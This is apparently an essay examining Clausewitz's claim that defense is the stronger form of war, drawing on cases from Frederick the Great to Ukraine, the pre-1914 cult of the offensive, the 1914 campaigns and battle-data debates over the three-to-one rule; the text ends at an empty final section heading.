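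But Frederick's attacks were small, and he went no further. Clausewitz is sure that Frederick would have attacked the Austrians in Bohemia and Moravia again if the Russians, the Swedes and Austria's German allies had stopped joining forces against him. Most of that condition was met in May 1762, when Russia and Sweden both made peace with him. Catherine overthrew her husband, Tsar Peter III, that summer and recalled his troops, but she didn't rejoin the war. Apart from raids, Frederick used the opportunity to retake a fortress in Silesia, then settled for the borders of 1756. His attacks gave Austria another reason to negotiate but left it quite able to fight again.

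German historians later argued at length about Frederick. Delbrück saw him as a general who wore his enemies out, while the historians of the German general staff pointed to battles such as Rossbach and Leuthen. According to *the strategic consequences of the world war* (The American Interest, 2014), they were arguing about different things, since Delbrück meant the strategy of the whole war and the staff historians meant the conduct of campaigns. A king whose strategy is to survive the war can still attack in November to help him last until spring.

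Clausewitz could still say that Frederick was too tired to invade Bohemia in late 1762, so the moment to counterattack had not yet come. He could say the same of any defender who never counterattacks, and he does write that in all the examples against his view, the time for striking back had not arrived. As a statement about history, his claim therefore allows no counterexample.

The claim that a defense must end in a counterattack can be tested if it is read as advice. A defender who was strong enough to strike back, chose not to, and was safe afterward would be evidence against it, provided his strength can be judged separately from what he did. Frederick the Great in 1762 may be such a case, but his army was so worn out that it's hard to be sure he was strong enough to strike back.

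### Later defenders

In October 1949, near the end of the Chinese civil war, about 9,000 Communist soldiers landed on Kinmen, a small island just off the mainland. The Nationalists killed or captured nearly all of them. For decades the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek promised to reconquer the mainland, and his staff planned an invasion, but he never launched it. His successors still held Kinmen seventy-five years after the battle. By Clausewitz's reasoning, the right moment to counterattack never came, which is true but explains very little. The sea and, from 1950, the American navy provided much of the security he expects from a counterattack, because they made a second Communist attack dangerous. But the army that might make that attack had not been destroyed, so the Nationalists had to stand guard for decades.

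The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and left in February 1989, after losing almost 15,000 soldiers. The Afghan rebels, with American and Pakistani help, ambushed convoys and attacked outposts but never beat the Soviet army in a large battle. They didn't have to, because Moscow decided that Afghanistan wasn't worth more lives and money. Book I argues that a defender can win in much this way.

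Finland was less fortunate when the Soviet Union attacked in November 1939. The Finns stopped the main assault north of Leningrad within weeks, but their counterattack there on December 23 failed the same day. The Soviet army spent January bringing up more men and guns, broke through in February, and in March forced Finland to give up about a tenth of its territory. Chiabotti says that a defense culminates when it can no longer mount a counterattack, and on that front the Finns had probably reached this point by Christmas. They lost because they had no army capable of an effective counterattack. Still, their resistance had inflicted heavy losses on the Soviet army, and Finland remained independent.

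The world wars fit Clausewitz's argument better. In the First World War, as Chiabotti points out, the German army occupied France's industrial districts for almost four years after its opening attack failed. Stopping the Germans on the Marne in 1914 saved Paris, but it didn't get them out of the country.

Ukraine faces a similar problem in resisting the full-scale invasion that Russia began in February 2022. In 2024 Storring urged the Ukrainians to imitate Prince Henry by sparing their soldiers, waiting for political help and then striking. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the front had hardly moved in six months, and that in September and October Russia had lost more ground to Ukrainian counterattacks than it gained. Russia was still demanding land in the Donbas that its troops had failed to take, and two days of talks in Abu Dhabi produced only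 an exchange of prisoners. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that in early December Ukraine and its partners were preparing for further talks. The Ukrainians had largely stopped the invasion but hadn't yet given Russia enough reason to end it.

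## How do scholars read the claim, and has Clausewitz proved it?

Lieutenant Colonel Jacob Bright, writing in *Military Strategy Magazine* (Volume 10, Issue 1, 2025), thinks the war in Ukraine confirms that defense has the advantage. Other scholars doubt that Clausewitz gave good enough reasons for the claim, and they disagree about how much it mattered to him.

Jon Sumida, a historian at the University of Maryland, gives the claim the most weight. In a chapter of Strachan and Herberg-Rothe's *Clausewitz in the Twenty-First Century* (2007), he argues that it unifies *On War* and that Book VI is the book's culmination. Clausewitz announces the claim in Book I, explains it in Book VI, and uses much of the rest to prepare or support it. For example, his idea of "friction," the many small things that go wrong in war, supports the claim because friction hurts an army that has to advance more than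 one that can wait.

Sumida also connects the claim to Clausewitz's most famous idea, that war is the continuation of policy by other means. Governments attack for political reasons, and many do not strongly want what they are fighting for. Suppose a government is willing to lose 7,000 men for a border district. Taking it would mean losing 6,000 men if the defenders were in the open and 8,000 if they were behind earthworks, so the earthworks would deter the attack. A government willing to lose 20,000 men would attack in either case. On Sumida's reading, Clausewitz therefore thinks that the effect of a defensive advantage depends on how badly the attacker wants to win.

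This explains how Clausewitz could believe both that defense is strong and that most failed attacks failed for lack of will. But it also means that we can infer little about the size of the advantage from a long list of abandoned attacks, since a difference of 2,000 men was enough to stop one in the example.

By Sumida's account, other scholars have noticed the claim but given it little weight. A widely sold Penguin abridgment left out Book VI. Peter Paret, who translated *On War* with Michael Howard, thought attack and defense less relevant today than friction and genius. Howard acknowledged the claim but said little about it. The French political scientist Raymond Aron discussed it perceptively and at length but, in Sumida's view, missed its full significance. Sumida says Azar Gat, Beatrice Heuser and Christopher Bassford identify the claim but don't connect it to what Clausewitz says about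 politics.

Sumida is right that this is an odd way to treat the subject to which Clausewitz gave the most space. He is less convincing when he subordinates everything else in the book to defense. Someone who thought attack was the stronger form could still learn a lot from Clausewitz about friction or the political purpose of war.

### The notes on the manuscript

Part of the disagreement is about how finished Book VI is, and two notes Clausewitz left with his papers bear on this. In the first, dated July 10, 1827, he says he will revise the first six books to separate wars meant to overthrow an enemy from wars meant to take some land on the enemy's frontier, and to show throughout that war continues policy. Even unrevised, he writes, the six books may contain ideas that could revolutionize the theory of war.

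Sumida thinks Clausewitz meant the superiority of defense. That is possible, since Clausewitz knew most people believed the opposite. But he doesn't say which ideas he meant, and the only ones he names in the note are the two kinds of war and the role of policy.

In the other note, which is undated, Clausewitz calls Book VI a mere essay and says that only the first chapter of Book I is complete. His widow printed it after the note of 1827, and scholars have usually dated it to 1830. If that is right, it is his last known opinion of Book VI. In 1989 Gat argued that she had the order wrong and that Clausewitz wrote the undated note in 1827 or earlier, which would have given him about three years to improve the book afterward. Sumida relies on Gat's argument and adds that Book VI is twice as long as the next longest book and deals directly with politics, which suggests to him that Clausewitz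 reworked it after 1827.

The length doesn't prove much, because unrevised drafts are often long, and Clausewitz expected his revision to remove "a good deal of dross" from the first six books.

Donker (2016), in *The Genesis of Clausewitz's On War Reconsidered*, argues that the surviving manuscripts also count against Gat's order. Clausewitz's archive disappeared in the Second World War, but fair copies of Books I and II survive in Berlin, and Donker identifies them as the versions Clausewitz had in front of him in July 1827. Donker's comparison with the printed text shows that Clausewitz later replaced the first three chapters of Book I and kept the other five. If the undated note were the earlier one, Clausewitz would have later thrown out the only chapter he considered finished and kept five he had considered unfinished. He more likely meant the new first chapter.

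This isn't conclusive, since a writer can like a chapter and later discard it after having a better idea. But the widow's order doesn't require Clausewitz to have changed his mind.

Donker also weakens the argument from politics. He thinks the first version of *On War* was a set of 177 aphorisms that Clausewitz began around 1816. The aphorisms already include the two kinds of war and the idea that war continues policy, so Clausewitz could have written the political passages of Book VI well before 1827. Donker is cautious about this evidence because the aphorisms survive only in print and Clausewitz may have altered some of them later.

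Sumida therefore probably overestimates how close Book VI was to its final form. But this doesn't mean Clausewitz had outgrown the claim. In the undated note he calls the superiority of defense evident, so a later date for the note means he still believed it near the end of his life. He was also still working on the argument when he rewrote the first chapter of Book I. One section of that chapter describes attack and defense as unequal in strength, and Donker counts it among eight sections that have no counterpart in the aphorisms.

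Aron urged scholars to read all of *On War* in light of the first chapter, which Clausewitz had approved. A reader who does this will treat the details of Book VI with caution but will still find the claim itself in that chapter. The historian Hew Strachan warns in Strachan and Herberg-Rothe that guesses about what Clausewitz would have written often reveal more about the guesser than about Clausewitz. The surviving papers don't show what a revised Book VI would have contained.

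Gat's dating of the text suggests that *On War* was nearly finished, but he doesn't admire the argument. In *The Clausewitz myth*, he argues that Clausewitz owes much of his reputation to the difficulty of his book. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Gat concludes that Clausewitz can't reasonably explain why defense is the stronger form. If Gat is right, more time for revision might not have fixed the argument.

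### Does the advantage come from politics?

*Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in the journal *War in History*, argues that Clausewitz's reasons mostly show that the merits of defense depend on the defender's political circumstances, and that he doesn't prove defense inherently superior.

Many of Clausewitz's reasons fit this description. A defender's help from militias, armed civilians and allies depends on his government's relations with its own people or its neighbors. A hated government with no friends abroad may get none, even when defending its own territory.

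Clausewitz's history of the Waterloo campaign provides a good example, which Sumida mentions for a different purpose. When Napoleon returned to power in 1815, he had fewer troops than the powers preparing to invade France, so by Clausewitz's theory he should have waited for them. Clausewitz thought a defensive strategy would have been much more effective if the French people had fully supported Napoleon. But the country was divided, which forced him to attack. So Clausewitz recognized a case in which a weaker side, at home and under a general who knew how to defend, couldn't use the stronger form.

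The best reply is that Napoleon lacked only some of the advantages of defending. He couldn't safely give up provinces and wait for the invaders to weaken, because his support might have collapsed first. But his troops would still have found it easier to hold a river line than to storm one. A trench protects an unpopular government's soldiers as well as any others, if they are willing to stay in it. Prussian garrisons surrendered strong fortresses in 1806, so that willingness can't be assumed.

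The political reading therefore explains the advantages of popular resistance, allies and long retreats well, but explains those of ground and surprise much less well. The war in Ukraine supports both conclusions. Of the four advantages that Bright examines, public support is political, and so is much of the supply, because allied governments send it. Psychological influence is hard to classify. Fortifications work without political support, although they need funding.

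Sumida's reading is closer to *Righteous Resistance* than one might expect. He says Clausewitz devised his best-known concepts to explain the strength of defense under the conditions of his time, not as universal truths. He also thinks Clausewitz had in mind Prussia, the smallest and most exposed of the great powers. As advice to Prussia, the claim doesn't have to hold for every defender. But Clausewitz wrote that defense is stronger "in itself," and his political reasons are not enough to support that broader claim.

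### Is the claim true by definition?

One can object to Clausewitz that an undecided campaign counts as a success for the defender, so the defender may succeed more often because his goal is easier, not because defense is the stronger form of war. Similarly, a chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament is more likely to get what he needs than an equally good opponent who has to win the game, but nobody would conclude that he plays a stronger kind of chess.

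Klauss's reading of Clausewitz is especially open to this objection. He thinks Clausewitz's early arguments failed because they relied on outside factors such as time, geography and numbers. He thinks Clausewitz later put the claim on a sound basis by arguing that defense is stronger because mere self-preservation takes less effort. This argument is tidier, but it makes the claim less informative, because almost any lesser aim takes less effort than a greater one. A general would learn something new only from the outside factors.

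Still, the claim isn't true by definition. The definition counts draws as successes for the defender, but it doesn't determine how often equal armies draw or who wins the rest of the time. Suppose four out of ten campaigns between equal armies end in a draw. If the invader wins five of the other six, each side ends up with the province five times in ten, so neither form is stronger. If the invader wins all six, attack is the stronger form.

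In general, if a campaign ends either with the invader holding the province or with the defender keeping it, attack is stronger when invaders win more than half of all campaigns between equal armies. That could happen, so the claim is empirical, but it implies very little about fighting. In the first case, the two forms were only equally strong even though invaders won five decided campaigns for every one they lost.

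The draws also matter less in a period when wars end quickly. If only one campaign in twenty ends in a draw, the attacker needs only a small advantage in the fighting for attack to be the stronger form.

Clausewitz partly anticipated the objection. In *Offence and Defence* he derives the possessor's advantage from the concept of defense, but he adds a separate advantage, the help of the ground, that belongs only to war. This second advantage doesn't follow from the definition of defense, so he has to show it from the way armies fight.

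### Two meanings of "stronger"

A more serious charge is that Clausewitz changes the meaning of "stronger" in the course of his argument. He begins by saying that a province is easier to keep than to take, and concludes that defense is the stronger form of war, which most readers will take to mean that an army fights better when it defends.

If Clausewitz meant only that defense is the easier task, his explanation in the first chapter of Book I of why armies so often sit still would fail. In that explanation, a commander doesn't attack even when waiting favors his enemy, because he would give up the advantage of defending.

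B gets weaker every week, so an undecided campaign is bad for him. If the advantage of defense consisted only of keeping what one has when nothing is decided, B would lose nothing he cared about by attacking. He would do best to attack at once, unless attacking made the fighting itself harder. The argument in the one chapter Clausewitz considered finished therefore depends on the claim about fighting.

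The best reply to the charge is that the easier task helps produce the advantage in fighting. An army that only has to keep a province can wait, so it can dig in on a good hill, and the army that has to take the province must attack it there. Clausewitz makes a similar point in the second chapter of Book I, where he says that a side's relative strength is greatest when it seeks only to defend itself.

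This is probably how he thought the two ideas were connected, and it removes the suspicion that he was playing with a word. But the connection only tends to hold. A defender whose capital stands on an open plain may have to fight there. How much a hill helps also depends on the weapons of the day and on whether the attacker can go around it. The fact that the defender wants less doesn't determine any of this.

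### Does "other things equal" remove the cases that matter?

Generals seldom attack an equally strong army if they can avoid it, so most real attacks fall outside Clausewitz's comparison. The condition that other things be equal also means that a defender's defeat can almost never disprove the claim. Sumida notes that Clausewitz used the 1814 campaign in France to illustrate the potential strength of defense, although the invaders took Paris and Paret called the campaign one of the most successful offensives in the history of war.

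Defense can be the stronger form of war even when the defender loses. Rain makes driving more dangerous, other things equal, even if a particular wet day has fewer accidents because people stay at home. Similarly, Napoleon's defeat in 1814 by much larger armies doesn't show that he would have done better by attacking them in Germany. A general usually can't choose how many men he has, but he can often choose whether to advance. Clausewitz tries to tell him which choice gives the same army a better chance.

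The condition of equal numbers causes trouble when the choice to attack or defend changes the numbers. Suppose a general with 50,000 men faces 40,000 today, but the enemy is calling up reserves and will have 70,000 in a month. Knowing that defense is better with equal numbers doesn't settle whether he should attack now or wait to be attacked. Clausewitz recognizes this in Book VIII, where he tells a small state with worsening prospects to strike first.

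Clausewitz's argument also depends on what he holds equal. He sets aside numbers and courage but counts fortresses, loyal inhabitants and friendly neighbors among the strengths of defense, although these also vary from one defender to the next. If they are part of defense, he is comparing a well-placed defender with an invader far from home, and it isn't surprising that defense comes out stronger. If he held them equal too, his argument would have to rely on waiting, terrain and surprise.

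Clausewitz could answer that people defending their own country usually have these things, so a theory of war should include them. That is reasonable, but it supports a claim about most defenders, not the claim he wanted to make about defense itself.

Clausewitz's proof therefore falls short of his claim. He shows that holding a province is easier than taking it, unless attackers have a large advantage in the fighting or few campaigns end undecided. He also gives good reasons to think that in his own day a prepared army usually fought better on the defensive. But he doesn't show that this must be true in every period, and his account of how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other can't establish it.

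### What would count as evidence against it?

Sumida takes Clausewitz's claim to be about a defender who saves his army, retreats if he has to, and has a people willing to go on fighting. On that reading, the fall of a government that gives up after one lost battle would be only weak evidence against the claim. The claim would be in doubt if defenders like that regularly lost for good to attackers who were no stronger than they were.

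Sumida might not accept even this as the right kind of test. According to *Decoding Clausewitz*, a review of his 2008 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he thinks Clausewitz wrote a theory of practice, meant to train officers' judgment by having them reconstruct the decisions of past commanders. The test would then be whether officers trained this way make better decisions. That would be very hard to measure, and a training method can be useful even if one of the propositions taught with it is false.

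Scholars who follow Aron in trusting the first chapter of Book I could test the claim by studying the pauses in war, which Clausewitz attributes to both the strength of defense and poor information. If armies stopped pausing once they could see each other clearly, poor information would have been the main cause, and the advantage of defense would be smaller than he thought.

Comparing defenders who had popular support and allies with defenders who lacked them would help test the political reading. If those without them did no better than similar armies that attacked, the advantage wouldn't be inherent in defense. If they did about as well as the other defenders, *Righteous Resistance* would have overstated the importance of politics.

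Testing the claim about fighting requires evidence from battles in which the attackers and defenders were about equal in numbers and quality, or for which the historian can correct for the difference. The claim would be weaker if attackers in such battles won at least as often as defenders and lost no more men. The possessor's advantage could exist even then, because a defender can lose most of the battles and still hold the province when the attacker goes home.

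## Why did armies before 1914 prefer to attack?

In August 1914 Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all began the First World War by attacking. Their infantry carried rifles with about three times the range and rate of fire of those used in the 1860s, and machine guns added to the fire. These weapons most helped soldiers who stayed behind cover, which gave officers more reason than before to take seriously Clausewitz's claim that defense is the stronger form of war. Many officers revered Clausewitz but ignored this claim or found reasons to dismiss it.

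In *Clausewitz*, the historian Michael Howard traces this preference to how *On War* became famous. For decades few people read it. Then Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, said that it, the Bible and Homer had influenced him most. The book immediately became fashionable, but officers mostly learned the parts Moltke cared about, such as destroying the enemy's army in battle and keeping plans flexible. By 1900 French officers had a craze for Clausewitz too.

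Moltke took the strength of defense seriously. In the 1860s he devised a way to combine strategic attack with tactical defense, in which an army invades, takes up a good position and lets the enemy attack it. This is consistent with Clausewitz, who counted Frederick as the defender at Mollwitz because he already held Silesia. Later planners still planned to invade but were much less interested in letting the enemy attack.

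### What did Clausewitz's admirers say about Book VI?

Rudolf von Caemmerer, a German general who wrote about Clausewitz, noted in 1905 that opposition to the claim that defense is the stronger form of war had never stopped. Colmar von der Goltz, the most widely read opponent, wrote, "He who stays on the defensive does not make war, he endures it." In *The Nation in Arms* (1883), he argued that Clausewitz would have changed his mind if he had lived to revise *On War*, because the claim didn't fit Clausewitz's teaching about destroying the enemy.

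Clausewitz had made nearly the same remark in Book I, and his model defender tries to destroy the attacking army, so Goltz was criticizing a passive defense that Clausewitz also rejected. Goltz's guess about the revision is also weak, since Clausewitz listed the superiority of defense among the propositions he considered evident.

Another way to set the claim aside was to attribute it to Clausewitz's own experience. The preface to *Grundgedanken über Krieg und Kriegführung*, a selection from *On War* published under the German Empire, traces it mainly to what he saw in Russia in 1812. The writer adds that praise of defense seems all the more foreign because everyone knows how highly the German army values the offensive. Clausewitz's experience may well explain his belief, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

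Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German general and popular author, accepted that defense was the stronger form of fighting but thought attack was far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. Armies had become so large, he argued, that a defender who guessed wrong about the enemy's route would need too long to move his troops. This was a reasonable worry, since Clausewitz gave little thought to armies of a million men. But railways could help the defender, because he could use his own lines while the invader had to repair the ones he captured.

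In France, Ferdinand Foch taught at the staff college and published his *Principles of War* in 1903. Howard calls it virtually an abstract of Clausewitz's views, though Foch used other pages of *On War* to support attacking. He also offered a mathematical proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

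Foch's proof leaves out cover. Suppose the defenders are in a trench, so that one in a hundred of their shots hits someone, but only one in a thousand of the attackers' shots does. At one shot a minute, Foch's 2,000 attackers hit 2 men and his 1,000 defenders hit 10. At ten shots a minute, the attackers hit 20 and the defenders 100. By Foch's own reasoning, faster guns now favor the defenders, whose margin grows from 8 hits a minute to 80. Foch also gave his attackers twice as many men, whereas Clausewitz's claim is about equal forces.

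In two lectures in 1911, Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, who headed the operations bureau of the French general staff, argued that an army could make itself safe by attacking so fast and violently that the enemy could only parry. This assumes that the first clash ties up the enemy's whole army. Clausewitz's model defender keeps a large reserve to prevent that.

These writers also dropped Clausewitz's distinction between wars to overthrow an enemy and wars for a limited object. Goltz expected any war between great powers to be a struggle for life or death. Jean Colin, a French military historian, thought that modern armies filled the whole theater of war and would march at each other until one of them won. If every enemy is that determined, a defender can't hope that the attacker will hesitate and go home, which removes one of Clausewitz's main reasons for waiting. Pfitzner (2022), in *War Without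 Policy*, argues that the German army treated the enemy's total defeat as the aim of every war, whatever the government wanted. An army that thinks this way has little use for defense, because its aim is negative.

### The cult of the offensive

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that a widespread belief in the attacker's advantage helped cause the First World War. Soldiers, politicians and much of the public in Europe held this belief, he argues, although the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown how well entrenched men with modern rifles could defend themselves. Officers often answered that high morale would carry an attack through the fire, and that attacking raised morale. Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, wrote of a "cult of the offensive" in his memoirs.

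Van Evera's explanation of how the preference for attack led to war depends largely on the value of moving first. Suppose two armies are equal, but the one that mobilizes first will outnumber the other by two to one for a few days. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, this temporary lead is of little use. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the lead may decide the war, and neither government can safely wait while the other mobilizes. Governments that believe in the attack will therefore mobilize early and hide their preparations. They will also be more tempted to strike before a rival grows stronger.

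The crisis of July 1914 shows signs of this reasoning. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The German plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately after mobilization, which left hardly any time for diplomacy.

German leaders also hoped that other states would give way to a strong attacker. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the general staff and nephew of the earlier Moltke, thought Belgium might come to terms, and the foreign secretary expected Britain to stay neutral. But in August 1914 Belgium fought and Britain joined the war, which broadly fits Clausewitz's argument about allies.

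In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1984) argues that the weapons of the time should have made Europe very stable, but that offensive plans made every state afraid of invasion. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he attributes the plans largely to the needs of armies as organizations and to planners' habit of oversimplifying their problems. Attacking lets an army set its own timetable rather than prepare for whatever the enemy does. An army that promises a quick victory can also ask for more money and independence than one that promises a stalemate. In France, many officers thought reservists were unfit to attack, so an offensive doctrine gave them an argument for keeping conscripts in uniform longer.

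This explains why armies with different problems arrived at similar plans. It doesn't explain as well why so many civilians agreed with them, since civilians such as newspaper editors had no military staff to enlarge. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, concedes that the roots of such illusions are obscure.

### August and September 1914

The French invaded Lorraine in mid-August. On August 20 the Germans drove them back at Morhange, where Foch commanded a corps. Two days later, French columns marching through fog in the Ardennes ran into German troops who were also advancing but often took cover sooner. About 27,000 French soldiers died that day, the deadliest in the French army's history. By common estimates, around 75,000 had died by the end of the month. The Strategy Bridge's *A Cult of Lethality?* (2018) blames faith in the offensive for nearly a million French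 casualties in the opening months. But that is roughly the number of dead, wounded and missing for all of 1914, including the autumn battles in which the French were often defending.

Attackers did badly in the east too. The Serbs drove out an Austrian invasion within two weeks. A Russian army invaded East Prussia, and the Germans captured about 90,000 of its men at Tannenberg. But in Galicia, where the Austrians and Russians attacked each other, the Russians won and took the city of Lemberg.

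The German attack in the west succeeded at first. Heavy howitzers wrecked the forts of Liège, and the armies on the German right marched through Belgium and northern France toward Paris. By early September some of the troops had walked about 300 miles. The Germans had left men behind to besiege Antwerp and Maubeuge and had sent two corps to East Prussia. Joffre retreated toward his own railways and used them to move divisions from Lorraine to a new army near Paris.

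That army attacked the German flank, and on September 6 the French and British turned around along most of the front. The German First Army swung west to protect itself, leaving a gap of about thirty miles between it and the neighboring army, and British and French troops moved into the gap. The Germans began to retreat on September 9. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, attributes the German failure to poor communication, too few divisions and severe exhaustion.

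The Marne is close to Clausewitz's idea of a counterstroke against an invader who has passed his culminating point. Joffre had not planned it that way. He retreated because he had lost at the frontier, but he kept his army together and recognized the moment to attack. Howard contrasts this with General Gamelin's failure to do the same in 1940.

The Germans stopped behind the river Aisne, about forty miles back, and dug in on the heights. The French and British attacked them from September 13 and gained almost no ground. This is unusually good evidence for Clausewitz's claim that defense is the stronger form of fighting, because the armies and weapons were much the same as a week earlier but the roles had reversed. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans had also found excellent ground and received fresh troops just in time. The French army lost more than 200,000 men in September,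 about as many as in August.

Strategically, the result was less one-sided. The German attack failed to defeat France, but it captured most of Belgium and a valuable part of northern France. The Germans could then hold this territory by defending, the stronger form of fighting.

### Did the planners know what they were doing?

Historians have since questioned whether generals misunderstood modern weapons. In *After Clausewitz*, Echevarria (2001) argues that German military writers fully understood what the new weapons could do, and blames the slaughter on poorly trained junior officers. In *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited*, Echevarria (2002) adds that officers had good reason to stress morale, because soldiers who have to spread out and advance under heavy fire need more courage and initiative than men who march shoulder to shoulder. On this view, officers wanted morale to complement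 firepower, not replace it.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 gave attackers some reason for optimism. The Japanese attacked trenches and machine guns, suffered terrible losses, and won. According to Stein, the Germans concluded that attacks could still succeed and bought many more heavy guns to break up strong positions. Some of those guns proved effective at Liège.

The belief that everyone expected a short war is also less widely accepted now. Stein reports that Goltz and the younger Moltke both expected a long one, although Alfred von Schlieffen, who had designed the original plan to attack France through Belgium, thought France could be beaten within weeks. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands partly so that a blockaded Germany could trade through Dutch ports. *The Great War*, an article on the site War on the Rocks, argues, however, that both sides planned for short, decisive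 campaigns. These positions are compatible. German planners wanted a quick victory because they feared that enemies with greater resources would win a long war.

The French and Russians had political reasons to attack. David Morgan-Owen, in 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), explains that Joffre meant his offensives to pin down German troops while Russia attacked in the east, and didn't expect them to win the war by themselves. The Russians had earlier planned to withdraw from exposed Poland to gain time, the last and strongest of Clausewitz's four methods of defense. They moved away from this after 1911, partly because a long retreat would have let Germany crush France first. Clausewitz compares a single attacker with a single defender, so he leaves out the risk that one ally could be defeated while the other waits.

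In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber (2007) argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, not because they feared their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Snyder replied in 2008, and the dispute has continued.

The critics are right that the generals were better informed than the phrase "cult of the offensive" suggests. Many of the quotations Van Evera collects come from speeches and training literature meant to encourage soldiers who might have to cross open ground under fire. But an officer can know that an attack will bring heavy losses and still badly misjudge what it will achieve. Foch's arithmetic was wrong about firepower, whatever its effect on morale. Joffre could also have tried to pin the Germans down by threatening them from good positions, which might have held many of the same troops with fewer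 losses.

Van Evera's account of the outbreak of war is harder to defend. Joffre, Moltke and the Austrian chief of staff gave their warnings about losing days or hours on July 29 and 30, after Austria had declared war on Serbia. The warnings help explain why the war spread so fast, but they explain much less about why Vienna and Berlin had decided to risk it. The historian Holger Herwig, in a chapter reposted as *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), points out that no government mentioned an unstoppable military timetable when it decided on war. Van Evera grants that the motives for the key decisions can't be known for certain.

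### Was it a misreading?

Officers who wanted to attack could find plenty of support in *On War*. Clausewitz calls the destruction of the enemy's forces the leading principle of war and scorns generals who hope to win without bloodshed. He also wants defenders to attack once they are strong enough, but he gives little guidance on when that is, so an ambitious staff could always decide that the time had come.

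Even Clausewitz's advice that a declining state should strike first if war is unavoidable could be used to justify attacking. German staff officers calculated that by 1917 Russia would be too strong to beat, and in December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better." Someone could accept everything Book VI says about the strength of defense and still agree with Moltke. But Clausewitz's advice applies only if war is coming anyway, and the general staff had largely assumed that it was.

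Goltz and Bernhardi knew what Clausewitz claimed in Book VI and disagreed with all or part of it. They and Foch misread him more in how they used the rest of the book. They adopted the decisive blow but dropped the waiting that was supposed to come first and weaken the enemy.

A better reading of Clausewitz might not have changed much. Howard thinks the generals fought as they did because of the politics and society of their time, not because some of them had read Clausewitz. Still, Germany had an alternative. In his later years the elder Moltke planned to defend against France and make a limited attack on Russia, and the general staff kept an eastern deployment plan until his nephew canceled it in 1913. With that plan, the Germans could have waited behind their short, fortified frontier for the French to attack in Lorraine, where the Germans did beat them in August 1914.

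## What do battle records show about the defender's advantage?

The Battle of the Aisne in September 1914 is useful evidence because attacker and defender switched roles while the armies stayed much the same, but it was one battle on unusually good defensive ground. Analysts have since compiled records of hundreds of battles, and attackers won most of them. This would count against Clausewitz's argument if the two sides had met on equal terms.

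### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers often say that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Nobody knows where this three-to-one rule came from. Christopher Lawrence, the president of the Dupuy Institute, suggests in the institute's *Category Force Ratios* that it may have originated in the American Civil War.

People also disagree about what the three-to-one rule means. In the version Trevor Dupuy describes in the Dupuy Institute's *Tag 3-1 Rule*, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage can count on success. A 2014 US Army manual instead gives the defender a better than even chance of success at that ratio. Other versions concern losses. According to a 1958 Army manual, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage loses a third as many men as the defender, but according to a 1992 publication by the research organization RAND, the attacker loses three times as many. The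 Dupuy Institute plotted losses against force ratios for 628 modern engagements and found no support for either version.

In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) uses Lanchester's square law to work out what the RAND version assumes. In this simple model, each side loses men in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it. Suppose 3,000 men attack 1,000, and each attacker hits 0.01 men an hour. The defenders lose 30 men an hour, or 3 percent. For the attackers to lose 3 percent too, the defenders must hit 90 men an hour, or 0.09 each. The rule therefore implies that a man in a prepared position is nine times as effective as the man attacking him. In general, the two armies lose the same percentage of their men when the defender's advantage in effectiveness equals the square of the force ratio. Davis chose this model because the mathematics is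 easy, and he warns that it describes most combat poorly.

The ratio of attackers to defenders also depends on where it is measured. Suppose 100,000 defenders are spread evenly over ten sectors of a front and the attacker has 150,000 men. He can put 30,000 into each of three sectors and use the other 60,000 to keep the defenders busy in the remaining seven. He then outnumbers the defenders three to one where he means to break through, but only 1.5 to one overall. Davis's estimate of the ratio an attacker needs to match the defender across a whole theater is also about 1.5, or between 1.2 and 2.1 depending on how well each side guesses the other's plans. In mobile fighting, where nobody has prepared positions, it falls to 0.8 or 0.9, so an attacker can be slightly outnumbered and still match the defender.

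An attacker who can choose his sector thus has an advantage that a count of the men there does not show. Clausewitz knew this from the thin defensive lines in the mountains in the 1790s, and he recommended keeping a large reserve. Davis agrees that a defender can remove much of the attacker's advantage by moving reserves to the threatened sector before the battle there ends.

The three-to-one rule became politically important in the 1980s, when NATO was worried about a Soviet invasion of West Germany. In 1982, the political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it to argue that the Soviets couldn't win quickly. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the military analyst Joshua Epstein used Dupuy's battle research to attack the rule in 1988. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended them in the summer of 1989, and the editors of *International Security*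 then ended the exchange.

US Army analysts studied 598 battles from Dupuy's records and found that attackers who outnumbered defenders by at least three to one won 74 percent of the time. Attackers won between 58 and 63 percent of the time over a wide range of lower ratios, including some in which they were outnumbered.

Davis's view is close to what he thinks Mearsheimer meant. He thinks the rule holds roughly for modern mechanized armies if strength is counted in tanks and other heavy weapons, both sides are equally competent, and the attacker moves head-on against prepared positions on good ground. The battle data include all kinds of attacks, so they don't contradict this reasonable view. But with so many conditions, the rule is little help in predicting whether an attacker who can go around the position will win.

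### How often do attackers win?

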